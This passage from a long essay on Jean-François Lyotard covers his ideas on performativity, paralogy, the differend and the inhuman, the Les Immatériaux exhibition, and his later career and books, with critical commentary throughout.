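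If research no longer serves emancipation or Spirit, those who pay for it need another way to judge it. Lyotard called this test performativity, the best ratio of output to input. It came from engineering and, in his account, entered science through technology. Scientists have to prove their claims, and because the human senses are weak, they need expensive instruments. "No money, no proof", he wrote, so the wealthiest have the best chance of being right. Since the industrial revolution, firms have also known that better technology brings profits, some of which they can reinvest in research. Whoever controls the most technology can then produce the most evidence and carry out the most decisions, and this power begins to be treated as a justification.

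The term could mislead English readers because the philosopher J. L. Austin had already called an utterance "performative" when saying it makes it so, as when a rector opens a university by declaring it open. Shalizi suspects that many readers missed the difference between the two senses, and notes that much of what Lyotard wrote about knowledge looks far more radical if read in Austin's sense.

By this test, universities should supply so many doctors and so many engineers, and students should ask "What use is it?" where they once asked "Is it true?" Lyotard added that relieving the poorest people's needs costs money without making the system more efficient, so a consistent administrator would help them only if neglect threatened the system's stability. He presented this as the logic of systems theory, especially that of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, and condemned it. He called it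 terror when officials told people to adapt their hopes to the system "or else", because people then fell silent or consented under threat, without anyone having refuted them.

Shalizi finds an equivocation here. Lyotard said that people now knew that justification could come only from their own practices of speech, but also that efficiency had become the justification for science. "Science makes technology work" sounds very much like another story about why science is worth pursuing. Lyotard's introduction makes the difficulty worse, because it lists the creation of wealth among the grand narratives, and people still seem to believe in that one.

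### Paralogy

Lyotard denied that scientists work by the test of efficiency, because calculating a ratio of output to input requires predicting the output, which is possible only if the system is stable. He collected examples of instability and of limits to calculation. Kurt Gödel had shown that a consistent formal system of arithmetic contains statements that nobody can prove or refute within it. Benoît Mandelbrot studied outlines, such as the coast of Brittany, that are too irregular to describe with the smooth curves of classical mathematics. René Thom described sudden jumps. For example, an angry dog attacks and a frightened dog runs away, but a dog that becomes both angrier and more frightened may switch abruptly from one to the other.

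Lyotard concluded that science advances by what he called paralogy. Researchers usually work within agreed rules, but occasionally someone breaks them and asks the others to accept new ones. Managers can order innovation and use it to raise efficiency, but they cannot order paralogy, because nobody knows in advance what it will be, and its importance may become clear only much later. Lyotard accepted that paralogy often turns into innovation, but wrote that scientists had ignored or suppressed some of their colleagues' strongest moves for decades.

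Lyotard's mathematical examples prove less than he wanted. He claimed that systems theory had "no scientific basis whatsoever", but Thom could write an equation for the dog's behaviour, including its sudden changes, and a short rule generates the irregular curve that Lyotard used to explain Mandelbrot. Neither result shows whether a ministry can plan a society. Perry Anderson reports in *The Origins of Postmodernity* (1998) that Lyotard later described his knowledge of the science in the book as "less than limited", and admitted to making up stories and citing books he had not read. He called the book a parody and "simply the worst of all my books". These admissions mostly damage the pages on mathematics and physics, and his argument about money and proof does not depend on those pages.

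### Open data banks and the forecasts

Lyotard ended *The Postmodern Condition* by arguing that computers could either become the perfect instrument for controlling society by the test of efficiency or give ordinary groups the information they lacked when they discussed the rules they lived by. To bring about the second outcome, he proposed to "give the public free access to the memory and data banks". Everyone would then have the same information, and the discussion would never run out because people can always find something new to say.

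He had already argued that this would not make the players equal, because when everyone has the same data, the advantage goes to whoever can connect it in new ways. He expected only a privileged minority to receive an education that encouraged this.

Lyotard said that his picture of a computerised society had "strategic" and not predictive value, but he also thought it had a good chance of coming true, and some of his forecasts were specific enough to check. Most were in his notes, and he took them from the trade press and official reports:

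| Forecast or report in 1979 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Home terminals would be on sale before 1984 for about $1,400. | Right, and pessimistic about the price in France, where the telephone service gave away Minitel terminals from the early 1980s. |
| All American schools would have a computer in the early 1980s. | Slightly early. Most had one by the middle of the decade. |
| Videoconferences between Quebec and France were becoming routine. | Right, though it took decades and the internet to make them routine for most people. |
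| Translating machines were well advanced. One system would let a translator produce 2,400 words an hour instead of 600. | Right about the direction. Software now translates whole documents in seconds. |
| A firm such as IBM might launch its own satellites, and the state might be only one user among others. | Right, with a different firm. SpaceX runs thousands of satellites, and in the war in Ukraine it has had a say in where its service works. |
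| Data banks and research teams were ending "the age of the Professor". | Wrong so far. Universities still employ professors to lecture. |

Lyotard's most important forecast, that scholars would abandon whatever they could not translate into computer language, was wrong. Shalizi explains that Lyotard, like many others at the time, expected that people would have to encode knowledge in a form that machines could reason with. Instead, engineers found that computers could store and search ordinary text and images as strings of characters and pixels. Language models later learned from ordinary text too, so even a scholar's book on Proust that could not be translated into computer language became training data.

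The Stanford entry praises Lyotard for foreseeing an economy in which knowledge is the main commodity, citing the influence of Silicon Valley. But Shalizi considers *The Postmodern Condition* fairly standard futurology for its date, and recommends John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* to anyone who wants a 1970s anticipation of the present.

### The dispute with Habermas

Lyotard's main opponent in the book was the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who also wanted to resist Luhmann's technocratic view of society. Habermas held that a norm is valid if the people it affects, discussing it freely, could all accept it for good reasons. Lyotard thought the cause was good but rejected the argument. He objected that no set of rules could be valid for every language game, and that agreement is only a stage in a discussion, lasting until someone disrupts it with a new idea. "Consensus has become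 an outmoded and suspect value", he wrote, but justice had not. He proposed that people make local agreements that those involved could cancel. He admitted that temporary contracts were already replacing permanent institutions at work and in the family, and that the system favoured them because they were flexible and cheap.

A defender of Habermas can ask why anyone should respect the variety of language games. If the reason applies to everybody, Lyotard has a universal standard, and if it does not, an official who prefers efficiency can ignore it. Lyotard cannot easily avoid the question, because he condemns winning consent by threats instead of refutation as terror. That condemnation requires people to settle disputes by free argument, which is close to what Habermas required. Lyotard could still deny that free argument ends in agreement, but he and Habermas disagreed less about what was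 wrong with technocracy than either admitted.

In a speech of 1980, Habermas defended modernity as an unfinished project of the Enlightenment. He blamed its failure on the splitting of culture into specialisms run by experts, and he hoped that art could help to reconnect knowledge, morality and everyday life. Lyotard answered in "What Is Postmodernism?", published in *Critique* in April 1982, where he remarked that some French critics of the Enlightenment "do not have the honor to be read by Professor Habermas". He asked what kind of unity Habermas wanted. He rejected an organic whole like Hegel's, and he doubted that a mere passage between separate kinds of judgement, as in Kant, would produce any real synthesis.

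Lyotard built his alternative on Kant's account of the sublime, a mixture of pleasure and pain that people feel when they can conceive of something, such as the infinitely great, but cannot picture it. He called art modern when it shows that something unpresentable exists. Proust does this with nostalgia, in well-formed sentences that still console the reader. Joyce breaks up the language itself, and Lyotard called this refusal of consolation postmodern. He now treated the postmodern as modernism "in the nascent state", when artists work without rules to find out what the rules will have been, and no longer as a period that follows the modern. This view helps answer the charge that he had told a grand narrative of his own, but it does not fit the 1979 book, where the postmodern age has a starting date.

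He also rejected the idea that anything goes. He gave the example of a person who listens to reggae, eats at McDonald's for lunch and wears Paris perfume in Tokyo. He saw this as "slackening", in which money is the measure of value because there is no other. The essay ends with a call to "wage a war on totality", since the nineteenth and twentieth centuries had shown that the dream of a unified whole leads to terror. This is unfair as a reply to Habermas, who wanted free discussion between separate spheres of life. Lyotard did not explain how that would lead to terror.

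### Judging without criteria

In *Just Gaming* (1979), a series of conversations with the editor Jean-Loup Thébaud, Lyotard tried to explain how people can judge once they have given up metanarratives. "We judge without criteria", he said, meaning that no theory of how things are can prove what anyone ought to do. Even "thou shalt not kill" does not settle cases by itself, since societies make exceptions for war and execution. People have to judge case by case, as Aristotle thought a person of practical wisdom does, but without Aristotle's belief in a purpose that the whole community shares. Following Emmanuel Levinas, Lyotard held that people find themselves under obligations before they have any theory of them. He did offer one test of injustice: it is unjust to prevent people from continuing to raise the question of justice. By this test massacre and terror are unjust by definition, so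 he could now condemn what he had been unable to condemn in *Libidinal Economy*. The test is much less useful for deciding, say, how high a minimum wage should be, because both sides can go on talking and one may still be wrong.

### The Differend

Lyotard called *The Differend* (1983) his book of philosophy. He worked on it for nine years and wrote it in 264 numbered paragraphs. He dropped the term "language game" because it had led readers to imagine players who stand outside the games and choose among them. He began instead with the phrase. He thought nobody could doubt that phrases exist, since the doubt would itself be a phrase. Gestures and silences can be phrases too. Each phrase involves someone it comes from, someone it addresses, something it is about and a meaning, any of which may be unclear until another phrase follows.

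Phrases belong to different regimens, such as describing, ordering and questioning. People can link phrases from different regimens but cannot translate them from one regimen into another. If someone says "The door is closed", another person may dispute it, ask who closed it, or take it as a request and get up. Some phrase has to follow, even if it is silence, but nothing in the first phrase determines which. Genres of discourse supply rules for linking phrases to achieve a goal, such as teaching, seducing or winning a case. No higher genre supplies rules for choosing between genres, and Lyotard used the word "politics" for the problem of linking.

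A differend is a conflict between two sides that share no rules for settling it, so a judge who decides by one side's rules wrongs the other. In litigation, by contrast, both parties accept the rules of the court, and the loser suffers a damage but has had a hearing. Lyotard defined a wrong as a damage together with the loss of the means to prove it. A worker can take her employer to a labour court over unpaid wages, but the court treats labour as something she has sold, so she cannot complain there that nobody should buy and sell labour. Another of his examples was the relation between coloniser and colonised, which he had known in Algeria.

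*The Differend* opens with the case of Robert Faurisson, a French lecturer in literature who denied that the Nazis had used gas chambers to kill. Faurisson said that he would accept only the testimony of someone who had seen a gas chamber in operation, and he counted only its victims as having seen this. Since the victims are dead and the rule excludes every survivor, it always leads to the conclusion that there were no gas chambers. The dead have suffered a damage that the rule makes impossible to prove.

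Lyotard exposed the trick clearly but then conceded too much. He argued that the Nazis had destroyed bodies, buildings and documents so thoroughly that historians could not prove the number of the dead, and that a historian who wanted to reopen the case could object at length that the number was unproven. The Stanford entry calls him "not always persuasive" here. Historians can establish a murder without the victim's testimony. They have statements from prisoners whom the SS forced to work at the gas chambers, confessions by camp officials, deportation records and building plans. Faurisson loses by the ordinary rules of historical evidence, and to that extent his dispute with the historians is a litigation.

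Lyotard made a better point about what remains to be said after the facts are established. He compared Auschwitz to an earthquake that destroys the instruments for measuring earthquakes. Survivors cannot state its force, but they have a strong sense that it was enormous. He thought the silence around Auschwitz was a similar sign that "something remains to be phrased which is not", and that those who notice it are obliged to look for new ways of speaking that can express the wrong.

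Lyotard explicitly rejected the relativist view, which some readers attribute to him, that the denier and the survivor have different discourses, each valid in its own terms. According to the Stanford entry, he did not see genres of discourse as goods in a market of ideas, because people can use one genre to silence those who speak in another, as the rulers of apartheid South Africa did, and justice may require those people to lose their power. It is harder to recognise who has been silenced, since Faurisson also presented himself as a victim of censorship. Lyotard can partly answer this with his definition of a wrong, because Faurisson could speak, publish and produce any evidence he had, whereas the people he wrote about could do none of these things. But this answer applies one standard to both, and it depends on historians having already established what happened to the dead.

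## Technology, Les Immatériaux and the last posts, 1983–1998

In May 1983 Paul Blanquart telephoned Lyotard about an exhibition. Blanquart directed the Centre de Création Industrielle, the design department of the Centre Pompidou in Paris, where the design theorist Thierry Chaput and a small team had spent a year and a half preparing a show on new materials. The president of the Pompidou wanted something more ambitious than the proposal Chaput had submitted in April, so Blanquart was looking for a well-known thinker to supply a thesis. Lyotard had never organised an exhibition. Broeckmann and Meijide Casas (2024), in *Lyotard’s Interviews on Les Immatériaux*, attribute the choice of Lyotard to the success of *The Postmodern Condition* and his long involvement with contemporary art. They add that writing *The Differend* had exhausted him and that an exhibition was a good distraction.

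Lyotard told Jacques Derrida in a radio conversation, which Le Monde published in October 1984, that he had a wider aim of looking for philosophy in the fields from which others were excluding it. People were calling philosophy useless, but he did not want to defend its old place in the schools, and industrial design was a reasonable place to start looking.

### Les Immatériaux

The exhibition ran from 28 March to 15 July 1985 and drew more than 200,000 visitors. Lyotard proposed the title, an invented word meaning roughly "im-materials", in an eight-page sketch of August 1983. Chaput had wanted to show what designers could do with new materials. Lyotard thought this preserved an old picture of the human being, in which a person has a plan and imposes it on passive material. *30 Years after Les Immatériaux* (Hui and Broeckmann, 2015) traces this picture through the catalogue to Descartes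 and his hope that people would become masters of nature. Lyotard replied in the sketch that no stable material remained, only "an unstable set of interactions" that people handle as a kind of language. If so, the planner's position was also in doubt, and he thought this doubt was what disturbed people about the new technologies.

He organised the show around a model of communication whose five parts he matched to French words beginning with *mat-*: a message's sender (*maternité*), receiver (*matériel*, or hardware), subject (*matière*), code (*matrice*) and physical support (*matériau*). This let Lyotard treat a perfume, a star or a skin graft as a message and ask where it came from and what code it used. He had analysed phrases in much the same way in *The Differend* and now extended the analysis to things.

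*The Making of Les Immatériaux* (Broeckmann, 2025) reconstructs a visit to the exhibition. Visitors wore headphones that picked up a different soundtrack by infrared in each zone. They first heard breathing while they looked at an Egyptian relief of a goddess giving life to a king. They then walked down a dark corridor to five small stage sets without actors, as a voice read from Samuel Beckett. Between the sets, paths led off into about sixty "sites", separated only by sheets of grey metal gauze that hung from the ceiling and stopped half a metre above the floor. A visitor might pass from laboratory-grown skin to protective suits for firefighters and divers, and then to pop videos or a photocopier. One site contained sheets of paper of identical size: one blank, one with a map, and one with a photograph of the same paper under a microscope, which showed the flat surface as a porous volume.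 Fewer than a quarter of the sites had video or computer screens, although many people remember the exhibition for its new media.

The organisers gave visitors no fixed route. The printed guide listed the sites along five paths, one for each of the *mat-* words, but anyone who tried to follow it would have had to jump back to the start several times. The catalogue described the sites on loose sheets in no set order. Chaput had written in the summer of 1983 that the sites should "make people feel rather than understand", which was also a principle of Lyotard's writing on art. The approach worked on Broeckmann, who saw the exhibition as a student in June 1985 and was deeply impressed, though he could make little sense of it. But hardly any visitors could have noticed the model of communication, so Lyotard's argument about Descartes mainly reached people who already knew his work or studied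 the catalogue afterwards.

The exhibition also included one of the earliest experiments in writing over a computer network. In the autumn of 1984 the organisers lent computers, linked by telephone line, to about thirty writers, scientists and philosophers, including Derrida, and asked them to define fifty words, such as "author", "body" and "immortality", and to comment on one another's definitions. The results filled a volume of the catalogue, titled *Épreuves d'écriture* ("Trials of writing"), and visitors could read them on terminals. Contributors signed their entries, so the experiment resembled a slow internet forum more than an authorless text.

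### Who made the exhibition

For forty years most people who wrote about *Les Immatériaux* named only Lyotard as its curator. Broeckmann, a curator himself, doubted that one person could have done the work and spent ten years in the archives finding out who did what.

Lyotard chose the Egyptian relief and a painting by his friend Jacques Monory. He also chose the most distressing site, where white figures hung in front of a projected image of an emaciated camp prisoner. The soundtrack was his idea, and he selected the texts with the writer Dolorès Rogozinski, whom he later married. But Chaput had planned the pop videos before Lyotard arrived, and had been discussing the photocopier with two artists since 1982. The chemist Paul Caro proposed the sheets of paper. Lyotard suggested a site on transsexuality, but the project manager Martine Moinot found the artworks and designed the installation.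 The architect Philippe Délis worked out the layout from the summer of 1984, in meetings where he drew as the others talked. Even Lyotard's catalogue texts contain borrowed material, including a reference to Kevlar fibres from Chaput's proposal of April 1983.

Lyotard would not have objected to this correction. He called the team "a mind with seven heads", and in interviews he insisted that his view of the exhibition had no priority over anyone else's. But Broeckmann's evidence also shows that Lyotard was the main writer of the papers that set out the concept, and that he proposed the title and the five-part scheme. He was therefore responsible for most of the theory, though other people were responsible for most of the objects.

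### The Inhuman

In October 1985, three months after the exhibition closed, Lyotard gave a talk on art and communication at the Sorbonne. He asked whether a computer is ever "here and now", and whether anything can happen to it. Hui and Broeckmann read these questions as a sign of his mixed feelings about technology. He reprinted the talk in *The Inhuman* (1988; English translation 1991) with fifteen other texts, most of them lectures for non-specialists.

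In the introduction to *The Inhuman*, Lyotard used "inhuman" for two things: the technical and economic system that makes people serve efficiency, and something within each person, left over from infancy, that upbringing never completely shapes. He used education to explain the second. A kitten becomes a cat without schooling, but a child cannot speak, stand or work out its own advantage, so adults have to form it. Lyotard argued that if this education succeeded completely, adults would not have to struggle all their lives to conform. They would not want to criticise their institutions or escape from them, and it would be hard to explain why they write literature and make art. He concluded that everyone owes a debt to childhood that nobody can pay off.

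The argument shows that education is never complete, but not that whatever resists it is a single thing or dates from infancy. Adults also criticise institutions because their interests conflict, or because they have learned from experience that an institution works badly.

Lyotard called the way the system grows "development". Between any two related elements, a third can always be inserted that regulates their relation more reliably and with greater capacity. Money does this between two people who would otherwise barter, and banks and currency markets then do it for money. Each new intermediary makes further ones possible. In the stories of emancipation that Lyotard had described in 1979, history was moving towards a goal, but development needs none. It accelerates, and turns the risks it meets into information for the next step. Those in charge may support human rights or democracy in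 schools, but in Lyotard's view they do so because these make the system work better. Development also requires people to save time, which means quickly forgetting whatever is no longer useful. Writing and thinking are slow, because a writer has to go back towards something they do not yet know.

Lyotard also wrote here that it was a mistake to believe, "as happened to me", that the system could express the inhuman within people. He did not say when he had believed this, but the description fits *Libidinal Economy*.

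Lyotard had once carried money for a revolution, but the politics of *The Inhuman* are modest. He thought development had removed any hope of an alternative to the system, and asked "what else remains as 'politics' except resistance to this inhuman?" By resistance he meant that writers, artists and thinkers should bear witness to what the system makes people forget. He gave little argument that other kinds of politics were finished. He also said he did not hold the theory of development himself, because scientists and managers used it as a metaphysics to justify what they were doing. This makes it hard to tell how much of the diagnosis he would have defended, although his pessimism about politics depends on it.

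### The death of the sun

The opening essay, "Can Thought Go On without a Body?", began as a seminar at the University of Siegen in Germany and takes the form of a dialogue. "He" says that the sun will explode in 4.5 billion years, and that no other question is serious by comparison. Unlike a person's death, the sun's will leave nobody to think about it. He compares the body to hardware and thought to software. He believes all current research, from dietetics to particle physics, is secretly aimed at building hardware that would let thought continue away from the earth. He then raises a difficulty from the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, that computers proceed by yes-or-no steps, whereas people take in a vague situation as a whole and can pick out what matters before they have a rule for it. People learned to think this way by having bodies that see and hear, so an artificial mind would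 need something like a body too.

"She" agrees and adds further requirements. She says that people have to make room for what nobody has thought yet, and that this hurts because they are comfortable with what they already think. Machines that were only memories would feel no such discomfort, so "why would they ever start thinking?" She adds that the human body has a sex. Men and women each sense that they lack something they can neither supply nor fully understand, and the resulting desire keeps them thinking. The machines that leave the earth will need this desire too. The appeal to sexual difference is the weakest step in her argument, because people feel incomplete in many ways, and She does not explain why sexual difference should matter more than, for example, loneliness or the fear of death.

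The astronomy is loose, since the sun will swell into a red giant instead of exploding and the earth will become uninhabitable long before that, but this makes no difference to the argument. Dreyfus's objection is less convincing now than when he made it. He was criticising programs that followed rules written by hand, and language models trained on ordinary text now cope well with vague and ambiguous language, although they run on binary hardware. Their success also counts against Her view, because She found it hardly credible that a machine that doesn't suffer could do what thinkers do. She could still reply that thinking is more than producing the right results, but She would then need to say how anyone could tell whether it was happening.

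Lyotard had been interested in dying stars for some time. Wilson (2021), in *Philosophy as a vanitas*, places a turning point in California in the later 1970s, when he realised that astronomers were converting the light of dead stars into binary digits. He called the result a "mathematical double" of the sky. He returned to the sun in "A Postmodern Fable", included in a 1993 collection. It tells the history of life as a struggle between complex systems and the general tendency towards disorder, with human beings as one episode. Its hero is complexity, so Lyotard wrote of "the Brain and its Human" instead of the human and its brain. He added that the fable was meant for reflection, not belief.

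Other philosophers have used the story in opposite ways. According to *The End of Time*, Keith Ansell Pearson has shown that transhumanists, who hope to overcome human limits through technology, tell a similar story in earnest, and he criticises it as nihilistic. Ray Brassier welcomes the nihilism. He uses the sun's death to argue against phenomenologists, who tie all thought to the body and the earth, and argues that thinkers should give up meaning and purpose altogether.

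### Recent work on his view of technology

*Jean-François Lyotard and Postmodern Technoscience* (2022) finds a worked-out philosophy of technology in Lyotard's later writings, whereas readers had long looked for his view of technology only in *The Postmodern Condition*. On this reading, capitalism is the latest form of the pursuit of efficiency, not its origin. That agrees with *The Inhuman*, where Lyotard says that even the simplest living things are already technical devices because they process information to survive.

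Braun and Meacham (2024) apply the other side of the book in *A Plea for (In)Human-centred AI*. Engineers and policymakers often promise "human-centred" artificial intelligence, but Braun and Meacham argue that this idea of the human is too narrow. They want the discussion to include people's vulnerability and capacity for something new, both of which they connect with Lyotard's inhuman.

The philosophy journal Technophany marked the centenary of Lyotard's birth with a special issue, *Lyotard and the 21st Century*, edited by Yuk Hui and Pieter Lemmens and dated 2025 but published in August 2026. The issue starts from the position that his thought is worth more than the label "postmodern". In one article, Futoshi Hoshino examines Lyotard's habit of using words such as "terror", "inhuman" and "immaterial" both for the capitalist system and for resistance to it. Hoshino sees this as a strategy,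 because Lyotard believed that capitalism produces the avant-garde art that criticises it. The habit can also confuse readers, since Lyotard used the same name for the inhuman system and the inhuman within people while insisting that readers must not confuse the two.

Franziska Aigner uses Lyotard to answer Bernard Stiegler, a philosopher of technology who argued that philosophers had forgotten technics and needed to remember it. She draws on *Heidegger and "the jews"* (1988), in which Lyotard discussed Freud's idea that something can affect people even if they never registered it. Aigner argues that if philosophers never grasped technics, they cannot recover it by trying to remember.

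The most direct challenge in the issue comes from *System Failure* (2025), which uses Lyotard's own method to dispute his view that the system has no alternative. Kant had taken the enthusiasm of people who watched the French Revolution from abroad as a sign, though not a proof, that humanity could improve, and Lyotard adopted this way of reading history. *System Failure* treats several more recent events as signs of large cracks in the system. It also finds that events have confirmed what Lyotard wrote in 1979 about the growing influence of technology on politics. These conclusions are compatible, because a system can become more powerful and less stable at the same time, but cracks alone do not show that anything better would replace it.

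*Lyotard's Brain and/or the Mathematical Universe* questions the other inhuman, the one within people. In his own work, Hui has treated it as the part of a person that no algorithm can calculate, and as the source of human freedom. The paper points out that language models represent words in spaces with too many dimensions for anyone to picture. It suggests, as avowed speculation, that what people experience as incalculable may be incalculable only for humans. If this were right, Lyotard's reason for thinking that something in people will always escape the system would no longer hold.

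### The Collège, Irvine and Emory

Lyotard gave five of the sixteen talks in *The Inhuman* at events that the Collège International de Philosophie organised or helped to organise. Derrida, François Châtelet and two colleagues founded it in Paris in 1983 with the support of the Socialist government. It awarded no degrees and had no permanent professors, and anybody could attend its seminars for free. In these respects it resembled the early Vincennes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lyotard was a founding member and for a time its president.

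He retired from Paris VIII in 1987 as professor emeritus. By then he often taught abroad, and over the years he held visiting posts at universities including Johns Hopkins, Berkeley, Minnesota, Montreal, Siegen and São Paulo. His most important American base was the University of California, Irvine. UC Irvine Libraries' *Through Discerning Eyes* (2015) describes how literary scholars there built one of the first programmes in critical theory, the study of the ideas behind the interpretation of texts and society. Murray Krieger, who arrived in 1966, opened it to students from all the humanities. In 1976 he and Hazard Adams founded a summer school that brought well-known theorists to the campus. Krieger also directed the programme that invited Lyotard to a conference on the state of theory in April 1987.

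A year earlier, Lyotard had given the Wellek Library Lectures at Irvine, an annual series of three talks by a theorist, published by Columbia University Press. His hosts asked him to define his position in the field and explain how he had reached it. He answered that thoughts are like clouds, which have no exact edges and change while people are measuring them, so nobody can occupy a fixed position among them. Instead of recounting his career, he described three things that had made demands on him, law, form and events, and connected them with his boyhood wishes to be a monk, a painter and a historian respectively. The lectures came out in 1988 as *Peregrinations: Law, Form, Event*, together with his essay on Pierre Souyri and their break over Marxism. Biographers have relied on the book since. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for instance, cites it for his first teaching post.

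Some accounts say Lyotard became a professor at Irvine in 1987, the year he retired in Paris, but *Lyotard, Jean-François, 1924-1998*, an entry in the archival database SNAC, gives 1993. He then moved to Emory University in Atlanta as Robert W. Woodruff Professor, in 1995 according to the same entry. Irvine appointed him in French and Italian, and Emory in French and, by some accounts, philosophy. His American career thus depended largely on literature departments, as had the reception of *The Postmodern Condition*. Emory Report's *Colloquium will honor the late Jean-François Lyotard* (1999) announced a conference in his memory, at which Derrida gave the opening lecture, "Lyotard and Us".

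### Malraux and Augustine

Lyotard's last large book, *Signed, Malraux* (1996), was a biography of André Malraux, although he distrusted biographies because they arrange a life as a story in which one person develops from beginning to end. He had argued for decades that nobody is so unified, and that important events interrupt such stories. Malraux went to Indochina as a young man and was arrested for removing carvings from a temple. He later wrote novels about revolution in China, organised an air squadron for the Spanish Republic, and served de Gaulle as minister of culture.

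Malraux suited Lyotard as a subject because he had invented or embellished much of his own life. Lyotard treated the legends, which most biographers would separate from the facts, as something Malraux had made and signed, like his novels. This is a good way to understand a man who wanted to turn his life into a work, but a reader who wants to know what Malraux actually did in China needs a more conventional book. Lyotard followed his biography with *Soundproof Room* (1998), a short study of Malraux's ideas about art.

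Macey writes that Lyotard's cancer went into remission in 1996 and that he lived on borrowed time after that. He died of leukaemia in Paris on 21 April 1998, leaving a book on Augustine's *Confessions* unfinished. It appeared later that year as *The Confession of Augustine*, with a main text based on lectures, plus notes and fragments for the part he had not written.

Lyotard was interested in Augustine's difficulty in telling his own story in the *Confessions*, often called the first autobiography in the West. Augustine addresses a God whom he came to love late, and who had been within him before he knew it. He cannot say exactly when this presence entered his life, because it overwhelms the person who would have to remember it. Lyotard had already described the inhuman within people in similar terms, as a "familiar and unknown guest" that disturbs the mind and makes it think. He did not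 share Augustine's belief that the guest was God, and had looked for it in infancy.
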